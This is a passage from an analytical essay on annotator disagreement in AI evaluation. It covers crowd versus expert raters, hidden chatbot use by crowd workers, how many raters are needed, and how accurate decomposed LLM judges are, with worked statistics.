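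Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether rare labels tend to be errors. They ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. Of the 100 rarest, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Rarity is therefore a useful clue, but at least one annotator still defended each of the other 65 after a second look, so deleting rare labels to clean up a dataset would mostly remove labels that an annotator considers valid.

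Ranking the labels by how often the other three annotators accepted the reasons given for them uncovered 47 errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that a few trained annotators can detect errors more reliably than a large crowd. But the test favours the trained annotators, because their own group made the errors.

For roughly the same amount of work, a requester can get either a good estimate of how people split or a few people's reasons. The four annotators spent about 41 hours each, or 20 minutes per item in total. The 100 ChaosNLI labels for an item took about 22 minutes at the median speed for these items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts the repeated judgements to another use, reanalysing them to separate the difficulty of each item from stable differences between annotators.

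### Disagreement about whole responses

Annotators doing natural language inference at least have a fairly specific question to answer. Those who judge the quality of a model's response have to decide what quality means, as Ana and Ben did with the penguin answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied how the form of the question affects disagreement. They took 720 conversations from a dataset released by Anthropic, each with two responses from a model. The annotators, 33 people on a graduate computer science course, rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response from each pair. Two annotators judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

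Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. The two annotators picked opposite winners in 19% of the pairs they compared directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

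If about 10% of items were ambiguous in one format and 13% in the other, we would expect an overlap of about 11% by chance, so some items seem to be harder than others. But nobody did the same format twice, which the study needed for comparison. With only two annotators per item, a second round of ratings in the same format might also have produced a different set of ambiguous items.

Many of the opposite choices probably don't reflect stable differences in what people value, because annotators were only somewhat more consistent with themselves than with each other. The preference implied by a person's two ratings matched that person's direct choice 60% of the time, while two different people's direct choices matched 59% of the time. After allowing for chance, the gap was still small (a weighted kappa of 0.50 for the same person against 0.40 for different people).

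This matters for reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons of this kind. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that deleting the ambiguous items raised the weighted kappa to 0.70 or more, which was almost inevitable because they deleted the items with the largest disagreements. If some of those disagreements were sincere, deleting the items would remove them from the reward model's training data. Dsouza and Kovatchev also cite an argument by Siththaranjan and colleagues that combining everyone's preferences can favour the majority and ignore minority preferences.

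Clearer questions don't remove all disagreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes how people judged model replies for UPHELD, a dataset from the freelancing platform Upwork. Professional writers wrote conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe, and models read part of a conversation and wrote the next turn. Five annotators compared each model's turn with the human one for content and style, and judged whether the model's turn was a reasonable reply. All five agreed on only about 25% of the data points, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33.

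The 25% figure is consistent with fairly reliable annotators. If each annotator independently gave the most common score 76% of the time, all five would agree about 25% of the time, because $0.76^5 \approx 0.25$. Three equally reliable annotators would all agree about 44% of the time, so rates of full agreement can't be compared between projects with different numbers of annotators.

Some of the turns were controls, either a paraphrase of the human turn or a random reply. Annotators agreed most on these, which suggests that carelessness isn't the main reason they disagreed about the other turns. But UPHELD didn't record annotators' reasons or run a second round, so it can't show whether a disputed turn was hard to judge, ambiguous or a matter of taste.

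Subasic and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of difficulty. On a five-point scale, one LLM judge matched the winning human score 63% of the time when all five annotators agreed, but only 34% of the time when just two did. But the winning score is less certain when only two people chose it, and a new group of five might pick a different one. The annotators themselves matched it only 47% of the time on those items, so the judge's low match rate there is weak evidence that it was wrong.

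Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. A new pair of people labels a sample under the same instructions as the model. If the people miss the reference label on a share $h$ of items and the model misses it on a share $m$, then the task gets the blame for

$$\frac{h}{h+m}$$

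of the model's errors. Xu and colleagues apply this separately to near misses and to errors of two or more levels on the scale.

The formula is a rough rule. If the people and the model both miss 20% of the labels, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, although attributing all of them to the task would be just as reasonable. It also counts human mistakes as ambiguity in the task. Xu and colleagues try to limit these mistakes by choosing people who know the subject and giving them no time limit.

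### Adjudicating disagreement or keeping it

Researchers respond to disagreement in two broad ways. They can treat it as a fault in the instructions or the annotators' work and resolve it through training, discussion or a final decision by another annotator. Or they can keep all the labels and treat the distribution of labels as the result.

There are good reasons to resolve disagreement. Many disagreements disappear once somebody points out a mistake, as the preprint example shows. A benchmark also usually needs a definite answer to mark models against. Some disagreement comes from a badly designed question. In pilot tests for UPHELD, annotators struggled to pick the more reasonable of two reasonable replies, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable.

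People can reach agreement by following a rule that doesn't measure the right thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. Their detailed definitions produced high agreement, but also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

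Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, like Nie and colleagues, argue for keeping the split among annotators and testing whether models can predict it. In their view, the inference task is meant to capture how people ordinarily understand language. If half of readers think that a person gliding with a parachute is falling to safety, calling either half mistaken would misdescribe how people read the sentence. A trainer could get everyone to agree on a label, but only by teaching them a convention.

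The extreme version of this position is to keep every label, on the grounds that no answer to a subjective question is more correct than another. Kraus and Kroll reject this because annotators always make some mistakes, and the withdrawn labels in VariErr NLI support their view.

Their solution is to sort tasks by how subjective they are. When annotators count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is error. When they identify what an image shows, there may be some real ambiguity. When they identify sexist or political language, their answers depend on their backgrounds and beliefs, so researchers should keep the disagreement. The same task can include easy and hard cases. Most people would call "Easter is a Christian holiday" a factual statement, but they might disagree about whether "Bless them!" is religious speech.

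A task's subject doesn't fully determine how to interpret disagreement, because people can ask different questions about the same text. For example, a company may need to know both whether a model's joke about religion breaks its rules and how many users the joke would offend. Whoever wrote the rules can settle unclear cases, and an annotator who then ignores the ruling is mistaken. When annotators disagree about whether the joke is offensive, though, there is nothing to settle, because the company wants to measure that disagreement.

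Annotators can also disagree because a question has more than one valid reading. In REVEAL, some disagreements came from unclear references, such as a title that could mean a film or a television series. A requester can either rewrite the question to specify the film or the series, or accept both answers.

Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how easily the question can shift. They compared two classifiers meant to stop a company's chatbot from answering inappropriate questions. On 7,795 test questions, the stricter classifier flagged 988 that the other let through. For 50 of these, 80 people answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the question called for a subjective or value-based response. Most of the average ratings leaned towards "yes", so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter classifier.

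Kraus and Kroll didn't ask whether the chatbot should refuse to answer. Someone might agree that a question about the death penalty calls for a value judgement and still want a summary of the arguments. They also averaged the responses of about 16 people to each question. An average of "maybe" could mean that all 16 were unsure, or that eight said "yes" and eight said "no". Kraus and Kroll had argued for preserving that kind of difference, and it could have mattered here because agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21).

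### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote doesn't fit either position very well. If a question has a right answer, the annotator with the better reason should win, even if that is a lone dissenter who notices the flaw in the egg argument. If the question is what people think, the size of the minority matters as well as which side won.

Majority voting ignores the size of the minority, which can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose every joke by system A offends 40% of people, while one in ten of system B's jokes offends 60% of people and the rest offend nobody. By majority vote, none of A's jokes are offensive and 10% of B's are, so A looks safer. But on average, a joke by A offends 40% of people and a joke by B offends 6%.

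A majority vote also hides who disagreed, and when each item gets only a few labels, some groups of annotators may not have labelled it at all. If a fifth of annotators belong to some group and each item gets labels from five random people, about a third of the items will have no label from that group. DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations labelled for safety, avoids this problem because all 123 of its raters judged every conversation. A group that made up a fifth of those raters would contribute about 25 labels to each conversation. Researchers can therefore compare groups on the same conversations, and can better judge whether an "unsafe" label reflects a strict rater or an unsafe conversation.

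Keeping all the labels has a drawback too. If slips are as common as they were on the easy ChaosNLI items, a joke that offends nobody could still appear to offend several per cent of people. Gold questions can help estimate the size of this effect. For the most important items, a requester could also ask annotators for their reasons and a second look, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

### How many raters and items

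Projects usually collect three to five labels per item. That is often enough to catch annotators' mistakes when the question has a clear answer, but not enough to measure how divided people are. If people are evenly split between two answers, the standard error of the measured share is about 22 percentage points with five labels, 10 with 25, and 5 with 100.

Someone comparing whole systems can average over many items, but this doesn't average out differences between raters if the same few people judge everything. Suppose $R$ raters all score the same $N$ items. If $\sigma_r$ measures how much raters differ in strictness, $\sigma_i$ how much items differ in quality, and $\sigma_e$ the remaining scatter, the standard error of the average score is

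$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NR}}.$$

Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation is 10 points between raters, 20 between items and 30 for the remaining variation. If 5 raters each judge 1,000 items, the standard error of the mean score is 4.5 points. If 50 raters each judge the same 100 items, it is 2.5 points, for the same 5,000 labels. With only five raters, the error would stay at almost 4.5 points even if they judged an unlimited number of items. Some of this error cancels out when the same raters judge two systems, but not the part that comes from raters preferring different systems.

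Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used simulations based on real ratings to estimate how many labels are needed to compare two systems. The simulated systems produce labels, as an LLM judge does, and the better system is the one whose labels are more like people's. System A's labels were a fresh sample of human ratings. System B's were sampled the same way, but with a fixed share changed at random. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of labels at which a test could reliably detect that A was better ($p < 0.05$).

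They did this for DICES and for a dataset of toxic social media comments, keeping track of which rater gave which label. The table compares scoring the systems against each item's most common label with scoring them against the full distribution of labels.

| Dataset | Scoring | 30% of B's labels changed | 20% of B's labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Winning label | 5,000 labels (125 items, 40 each) | Not detected with 50,000 |
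| DICES | Full split | 1,000 labels (10 items, 100 each) | 2,500 labels (25 items, 100 each) |
| Toxic comments | Winning label | 2,500 labels (2,500 items, 1 each) | 5,000 labels (5,000 items, 1 each) |
| Toxic comments | Full split | 1,000 labels (50 items, 20 each) | 2,500 labels (250 items, 10 each) |

Using the full split took fewer labels in total in every case, but more labels per item. Earlier work by some of the same researchers treated labels on different items as independent and found that 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough with more than 10 per item. Ignoring who gave each label makes a comparison look more certain than it is. For the toxic comments, scoring by winning label seemed to need only 500 labels when the simulation left out annotators' identities, and 2,500 when it included them.

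The figures for toxic comments may still be too low, because only a few people rated each comment and resampling the same few people can't show how much a larger group would vary. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results looked similar to those for the toxic comments.

Testing a system on only ten conversations would also be unwise, even with 100 raters for each. In the simulation, system B's mistakes are spread at random over all the items, so any item can reveal them. A real system might do well on most topics and badly on one. If that topic came up in 5% of conversations, a random sample of ten would miss it 60% of the time, however many raters judged each conversation.

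## Crowd workers and experts in working evaluation projects

Calculations like these assume that raters read what they rate. When a project hires strangers online and pays them by the task, some don't read it, and the usual screening doesn't reliably keep them out.

### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowd workers and English teachers rate the same stories. Each of 200 prompts had one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an early language model that often wandered off the subject. The stories were up to 150 words long, and three people rated each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The crowd workers came from English-speaking countries and had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 90%.

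The table shows average scores for coherence and relevance.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers who saw one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The first row has ranges because the researchers ran the test of human stories on three days, with new workers each time. If they had run it only on the third day, they would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were as relevant as the human ones.

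When workers rated both stories for a prompt together, the gap in relevance grew to 0.79 points, mostly because GPT-2's scores fell. Karpinska and colleagues think that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous. But the workers still didn't agree with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.06 when the stories were rated side by side and 0.10 when they were rated separately. Each alpha covers only one kind of story, so it doesn't reflect how well workers told the two kinds apart. Showing human text alongside a model's therefore seems useful for comparing the model with people, but not for scoring a particular story.

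The teachers could tell GPT-2's stories from the human ones without seeing them side by side. However, the same three teachers had rated all 200 human stories a week before they rated GPT-2's, so they already had a standard in mind. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. Some of the teachers' advantage may come from practice, which workers on a trusted list, like the one for *Flickr30k Entities*, could also get.

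Many workers also rushed. Mechanical Turk overstates working times because workers accept several tasks at once, so the researchers measured the gaps between submissions instead. One worker with a reported average of 360 seconds per story had a true median of 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds for a human-written story and 87 for a GPT-2 story. On average, about 42% of the crowd's ratings came from workers with a median below 40 seconds.

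Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from workers and $187.50 from teachers. But if 42% of the workers' ratings are unusable, the same number of usable ratings from workers costs about $248.

### Workers who use language models

A worker can also hand the task to a chatbot. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that workers had used a language model to help write 33–46% of the summaries (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

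To get this estimate, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before such tools were common. It was 99% accurate on summaries held back from training. The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries as ChatGPT's, or 15 with a stricter threshold. The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of those at the stricter threshold. With only 46 summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%.

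*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger follow-up, run on Prolific in July 2023. The researchers first estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which differed in whether workers were asked not to use a model and whether copying was made harder.

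| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use a language model with an obstacle to using one cut estimated use by almost half. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of the ChatGPT website admitted using a model. The direct request may also have had a drawback, because among summaries that looked human, those written after it kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

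These figures are from 2023, and the researchers expected them to become outdated quickly. They noted that some tools could already read images or work without pasting, so both obstacles are probably weaker now.

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) supervised workers more strictly for *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. They hired 34 freelancers to write 903 answers to search queries, banned the use of language models, and watched a sped-up replay of every answer being typed. They had 86 answers redone because of spam or suspected use of writing tools.

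All of this concerns writing, but people who judge outputs leave much less to inspect. A rating of "4" has no writing style for a classifier to detect. Someone who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice may look like someone who reads slowly. Gold questions wouldn't catch many of these people either, because a model is most likely to be right when the answer is nearly certain.

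### Why copying can raise agreement

If annotators answering yes/no questions are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, two of them agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of items.

Now suppose that on each item, each annotator has a 50% chance of copying the verdict of one particular model, which is right 70% of the time. When the model is right, an annotator is right with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. When it is wrong, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Two annotators then agree with probability

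$$0.7\,(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) + 0.3\,(0.4^2 + 0.6^2) = 0.73.$$

The average annotator's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 75%, but agreement has risen from 68% to 73%, so a requester who monitored only agreement would think the work had improved. The accuracy of a majority vote of three has fallen further, from 90% to 79%, because the copied errors match each other.

A model may be more accurate than the worker. In the Prolific study, the summaries flagged as model-written kept more key terms than the others (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike (a similarity score of 46% against 27%). That might suit a requester who just wants good summaries, but it is a problem if the labels are meant to show what people think or to check a model independently. If workers copy from a model similar to the one under test, the requester is partly comparing the model with itself.

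### CrowdRAG-25

The best evidence for crowds here comes from the second half of Gienapp and colleagues' project. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a query using documents found by a search engine. The CrowdRAG-25 dataset has six responses to each of the 65 queries used for human judgements, three written by the freelancers and three by GPT-4o. For each of 1,352 pairs of responses, five Prolific workers answered seven questions comparing the two, giving 47,320 judgements in total.

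The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each question. The last column comes from a smaller test in which workers rated 47 responses one at a time on a four-point scale.

| Which response... | Pairs, all workers | Pairs, weakest workers removed | Single responses, weakest workers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
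| has a more consistent style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| covers more aspects? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| goes into more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| is clearer about how views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Workers answered all seven questions together, so each question cost the same, about 6 cents per judgement or 30 cents for five workers' answers. Agreement was highest on the two questions about coverage, perhaps because people can partly answer them by looking at how much each response contains.

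*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* treats the second column as evidence that the crowd is reliable once the weakest workers, roughly one in four, are removed. But the researchers used MACE to identify workers whose labels fitted badly with everyone else's, so removing them was bound to raise agreement. With about 16 pairs per worker, some of those removed may only have been unlucky, or had different tastes. Leaving out pairs on which the crowd was badly split raises the average alpha again, from 0.41 to 0.48, for a similar reason.

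The comparison between the last two columns is fairer because both have the same correction. Pairs did about twice as well as single responses, although Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement in both formats. Pairs also cost more, because six responses make 15 pairs. Based on the two tests' total costs, five workers' judgements on one question would cost about $5.80 per query for pairs and $3.70 for single responses.

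These results don't show that the crowd's verdicts were right. Three of the researchers acted as experts, but they judged only 30 pairs, all from the group that had split the crowd. Agreement among the three was very low (alpha = 0.03), so the responses in those pairs were probably hard to tell apart. Nobody checked whether experts would agree with the crowd on the other pairs.

The researchers also left out factual correctness, because judging it would mean comparing each response with its sources. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how people evaluate generated text, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. The workers in CrowdRAG-25 preferred GPT-4o's responses to the human ones on most questions, which helps show what readers like but doesn't show which responses were more accurate.

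### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

Checking the content of medical answers takes medical training. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) explains that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote rubrics, which list the criteria a good response should meet. A language model does the routine grading, and physicians judged some responses themselves so that OpenAI could check the model's grades.

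*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a response, then said whether the response met one criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

HealthBench's raters agreed more than three quarters of the time, but they marked criteria as "met" 77% of the time, so we would expect about $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 65\%$ agreement by chance. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. HealthBench has no matching set of verdicts on whole answers, so we can't tell from it whether splitting by criterion helped.

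Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why the labels vary. Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. But their model has no term for the response being judged, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality that both physicians noticed.

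We can use the disagreement rate to roughly separate disagreement about particular cases from differences between responses that physicians agreed on. If pairs of yes/no labels differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.1125, out of a total of 0.1807. Once we subtract the part due to differences in strictness, the first accounts for about 60% of the total variance and the second for about 22%.

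Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Other physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When the medical question itself had no settled answer, the odds were about the same as with no uncertainty. Giving physicians fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, but nobody rewrote the conversations to test this, and the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

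### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI used whole-answer judging for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional tasks such as making a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The company recruited people from 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Graders from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled deliverables, usually one by a person and one by a model, and explained their choices.

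Each comparison took over an hour. For each model, the main results used nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

If $H$ is 1 when an expert prefers the model's work, 0 when the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie, the agreement between two experts is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|.$$

Agreement was 71%. Two experts who flipped coins would reach agreement of 50%, or 56% if they chose at random between a win, a loss and a tie. If each preferred the human's work 80% of the time regardless of quality, they would reach 68%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which lost most often. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered labels and would have accounted for chance.

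The written explanations recovered some of the detail missing from a single verdict. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Blinding was harder, since graders might have recognised a model by its style, and Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

### One expert or several

When each comparison takes an hour or more, few companies can afford several experts for everything. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), a guide for developers on hamel.dev, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good. For a mental health chatbot, this might be a psychologist. The expert can take advice, but there are no conflicting labels to resolve. If a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one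 interaction, its product may do too much. The guide makes an exception for some large organisations and those that work across several fields or cultures, which may need more annotators and should then measure their agreement.

This advice works well when the expert is setting a standard, such as how cautious the chatbot should be, because a committee might take months to decide. It works less well when the question has a correct answer that the expert could get wrong, or when the company wants to know how different users would react.

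Experts make mistakes that they would recognise themselves. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers rescore the 60 most disputed stories without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one teacher contradicted their own earlier score, which the researchers attributed to lapses of judgement. The rate is probably lower for ordinary stories. After discussion, the teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness. With only one judge, the researchers would have had no disagreements to show which stories needed rescoring.

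The HealthBench figures suggest that much depends on the choice of expert. Differences in physicians' strictness produced a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they said "met" (a variance of 0.0043). This matters if a company plans to launch once 80% of responses pass, but it largely cancels out when the same person compares two versions of a product. For individual responses, a second physician would disagree with the first on more than one verdict in five.

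A company could keep its single decision-maker and have a second expert independently label 50 items. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, the two would differ on about 11, and discussing those should be enough to show whether the standard is clear to anyone else.

### Differences between projects

These projects differ in almost every respect, so comparing them doesn't show that experts agree more than crowds, or that criteria work better than whole-answer verdicts.

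| Project | Judges and screening | Task | Pay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpinska and colleagues | Workers with over 90% approval | Rate one story on four scales | 20 cents per story | Alpha −0.04 to 0.27 |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Qualified English teachers | The same | About 31 cents per story | Alpha −0.07 to 0.54 |
| CrowdRAG-25 | Workers with over 99% approval | Compare two responses on seven questions | About 37 cents per pair | Alpha 0.11 to 0.28 |
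| HealthBench | Physicians | Judge one response on one criterion | Not reported by Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% of cases |
| GDPval | Professionals who passed an interview and a quiz | Compare whole deliverables | "Well compensated" | 71%, with half credit for ties |

The HealthBench physicians had more training than the Prolific workers, but they also had a narrower question with two possible answers. GDPval's experts judged the hardest material, had the most time and were the most strictly selected. Any of these differences could affect agreement, and the last two figures aren't on the same scale as the others.

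The teachers and the Mechanical Turk workers are the easiest groups to compare because they rated the same stories in the same interface. But they differed in practice and time per story as well as expertise. To separate the effects of these factors, a project would have to change one at a time, as Freitag and colleagues did when they had professional translators use both ways of judging.

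## Splitting the task when a language model is the judge

GDPval's grading takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, so few projects could repeat it every time they change a model. Many use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or label outputs in place of a person. Splitting a task can make human judging even slower, but a model can answer dozens of small questions about every output fairly cheaply.

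Checks on these judges are often small. *EADC* (2026), a test of how well models comply with legal requirements, describes its LLM judge as much less labour-intensive than human evaluation. One legal expert scored 36 responses, and the expert's scores correlated with the judge's at 0.82. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.90.

Some projects also use a model to check the splitting. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), people rated how well software had broken passages into separate claims and counted the claims it had missed. An LLM judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.6 and 0.68, and the project then used the judge to label about 6,000 more instances. At a correlation of 0.6, the judge's verdicts account for only 36% of the variation in the human ratings. That may be enough to choose between three prompts, which was the project's aim, but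 not to trust the verdict on a particular passage.

People have been splitting tasks for models for several years. *DecompEval* (2023) has a model answer a yes/no question about each sentence of a text, then use those answers as evidence to judge the whole text. But a model doesn't get bored or tired, so some of the reasons for splitting a person's work may not apply.

### REVEAL's early test

Jacovi and colleagues used REVEAL to test four language models as judges of reasoning chains. In one version, the model read the question, the chain and the Wikipedia paragraphs, and judged whether the chain was correct. In the split version, it judged the relevance, type, attribution and logic of each step, and the chain failed if any step was incorrect.

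The scores are macro-F1, the average of two F-measures, one for finding correct chains and one for finding incorrect chains. A perfect judge would score 100.

| Judge | One decision per chain | Verdict built from steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |

Splitting helped every model. But because 80% of the chains were incorrect, a judge that rejected everything would get a macro-F1 of 44, from an F1 of 89 on incorrect chains and 0 on correct ones. Three of the four models did worse than this when they made one decision per chain, mostly because they were too lenient. GPT-3 scored 35.6, which is about what a judge would get by accepting every correct chain and rejecting only a fifth of the incorrect ones.

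Rejecting a chain because of any failed step makes a lenient judge stricter, even if its step verdicts are poor. Suppose a judge knows nothing and rejects each step at random 40% of the time. With an average of 3.4 steps, it would reject about

$$1 - 0.6^{3.4} \approx 0.82$$

of the chains and get a macro-F1 of about 50. PaLM-2-L and GPT-3 did much better than this in the split version, so their step verdicts clearly contained real information. Flan-UL2 did only slightly better.

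The split version might lose its advantage if most chains were correct. Suppose a split judge catches 90% of incorrect chains but wrongly rejects 35% of correct ones, while a whole-chain judge catches 45% and wrongly rejects 10%. When 80% of the chains are incorrect, the split judge is right 85% of the time and the whole-chain judge 54%. When only 20% are incorrect, they are right 70% and 81% of the time, respectively.

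The reference labels favoured splitting too, because Jacovi and colleagues built them using the same rule, counting a chain as correct only if the paragraphs fully supported every fact and every inference followed. About 77% of the chains had a step without full support, while only 18.5% had a logical error. A model asked whether a whole chain was correct might reasonably have accepted a true step that the paragraphs didn't support. The worked examples in its prompt could have taught it the stricter standard, but perhaps only partly.

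The step results give a different reason to split the task. The smallest model tested, a specialised classifier, was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step (88.4) but the worst at logic (47.3), where PaLM-2-L was the best (77.6). A requester who splits the task can give each sub-task to the cheapest model that does it well enough, as Gandhi and Strubell propose.

### Stricter or more accurate?

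A more recent experiment separates these two possibilities. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), LLM judges could say that the evidence about a claim conflicted, but they often picked a side. The researchers then gave each judge its own breakdown of the evidence before it chose a label, and changed nothing else. Each of the four judges corrected 42% to 55% of the cases where it had wrongly picked a side.

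However, most of the strongest judge's apparent improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more often, whether or not that label was right. On one sample, adding the breakdown removed 17 cases of wrongly picking a side but created 11 wrong "conflicting" labels. Counting only the first kind of error would have made splitting look much better than it was.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

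What to split can matter more than whether to split. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had models compare an answer with a reference answer and label it supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

Zhang tested four sets of instructions. One told the judge to list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference. Another told it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covered them. A third told it to do both. The fourth was a whole-answer rubric that told the judge to consider correctness and completeness without listing claims. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers.

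| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Half of the answers were exact copies of the reference, and the rest covered only half of its content. A judge that always said "supported" would therefore be right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 did barely better than this when it split the answer, because it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers.

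Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of things to look for, like the content units that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues gave to people. This method was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the whole-answer rubric and used 28–29% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

The benefit was specific to ASQA. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, the whole-answer rubric was already more than 99% accurate, so splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens for almost no gain. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer was up to about 3 points more accurate than the whole-answer rubric and used slightly fewer tokens.

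These results may not be a good test of piecewise judging, because Zhang's prompts asked for the verdict before the lists of claims. Models write their output in order, so a model that followed the prompt settled on a verdict before listing any claims, unless it reasoned first. The results show how a judge performs when its prompt also asks for lists of claims, but not necessarily how it performs when it judges each claim and then combines the verdicts.

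The output format alone seems to affect the judge's accuracy. The whole-answer version normally had a field for unsupported or missing points. When Zhang kept the whole-answer rubric but replaced this field with lists of the answer's claims, accuracy on 50 ASQA examples fell from 88% to 80% for Opus and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. These scores were close to the 78% and 58% the models got when they split the answer. A field for missing points may remind the judge to look for them.

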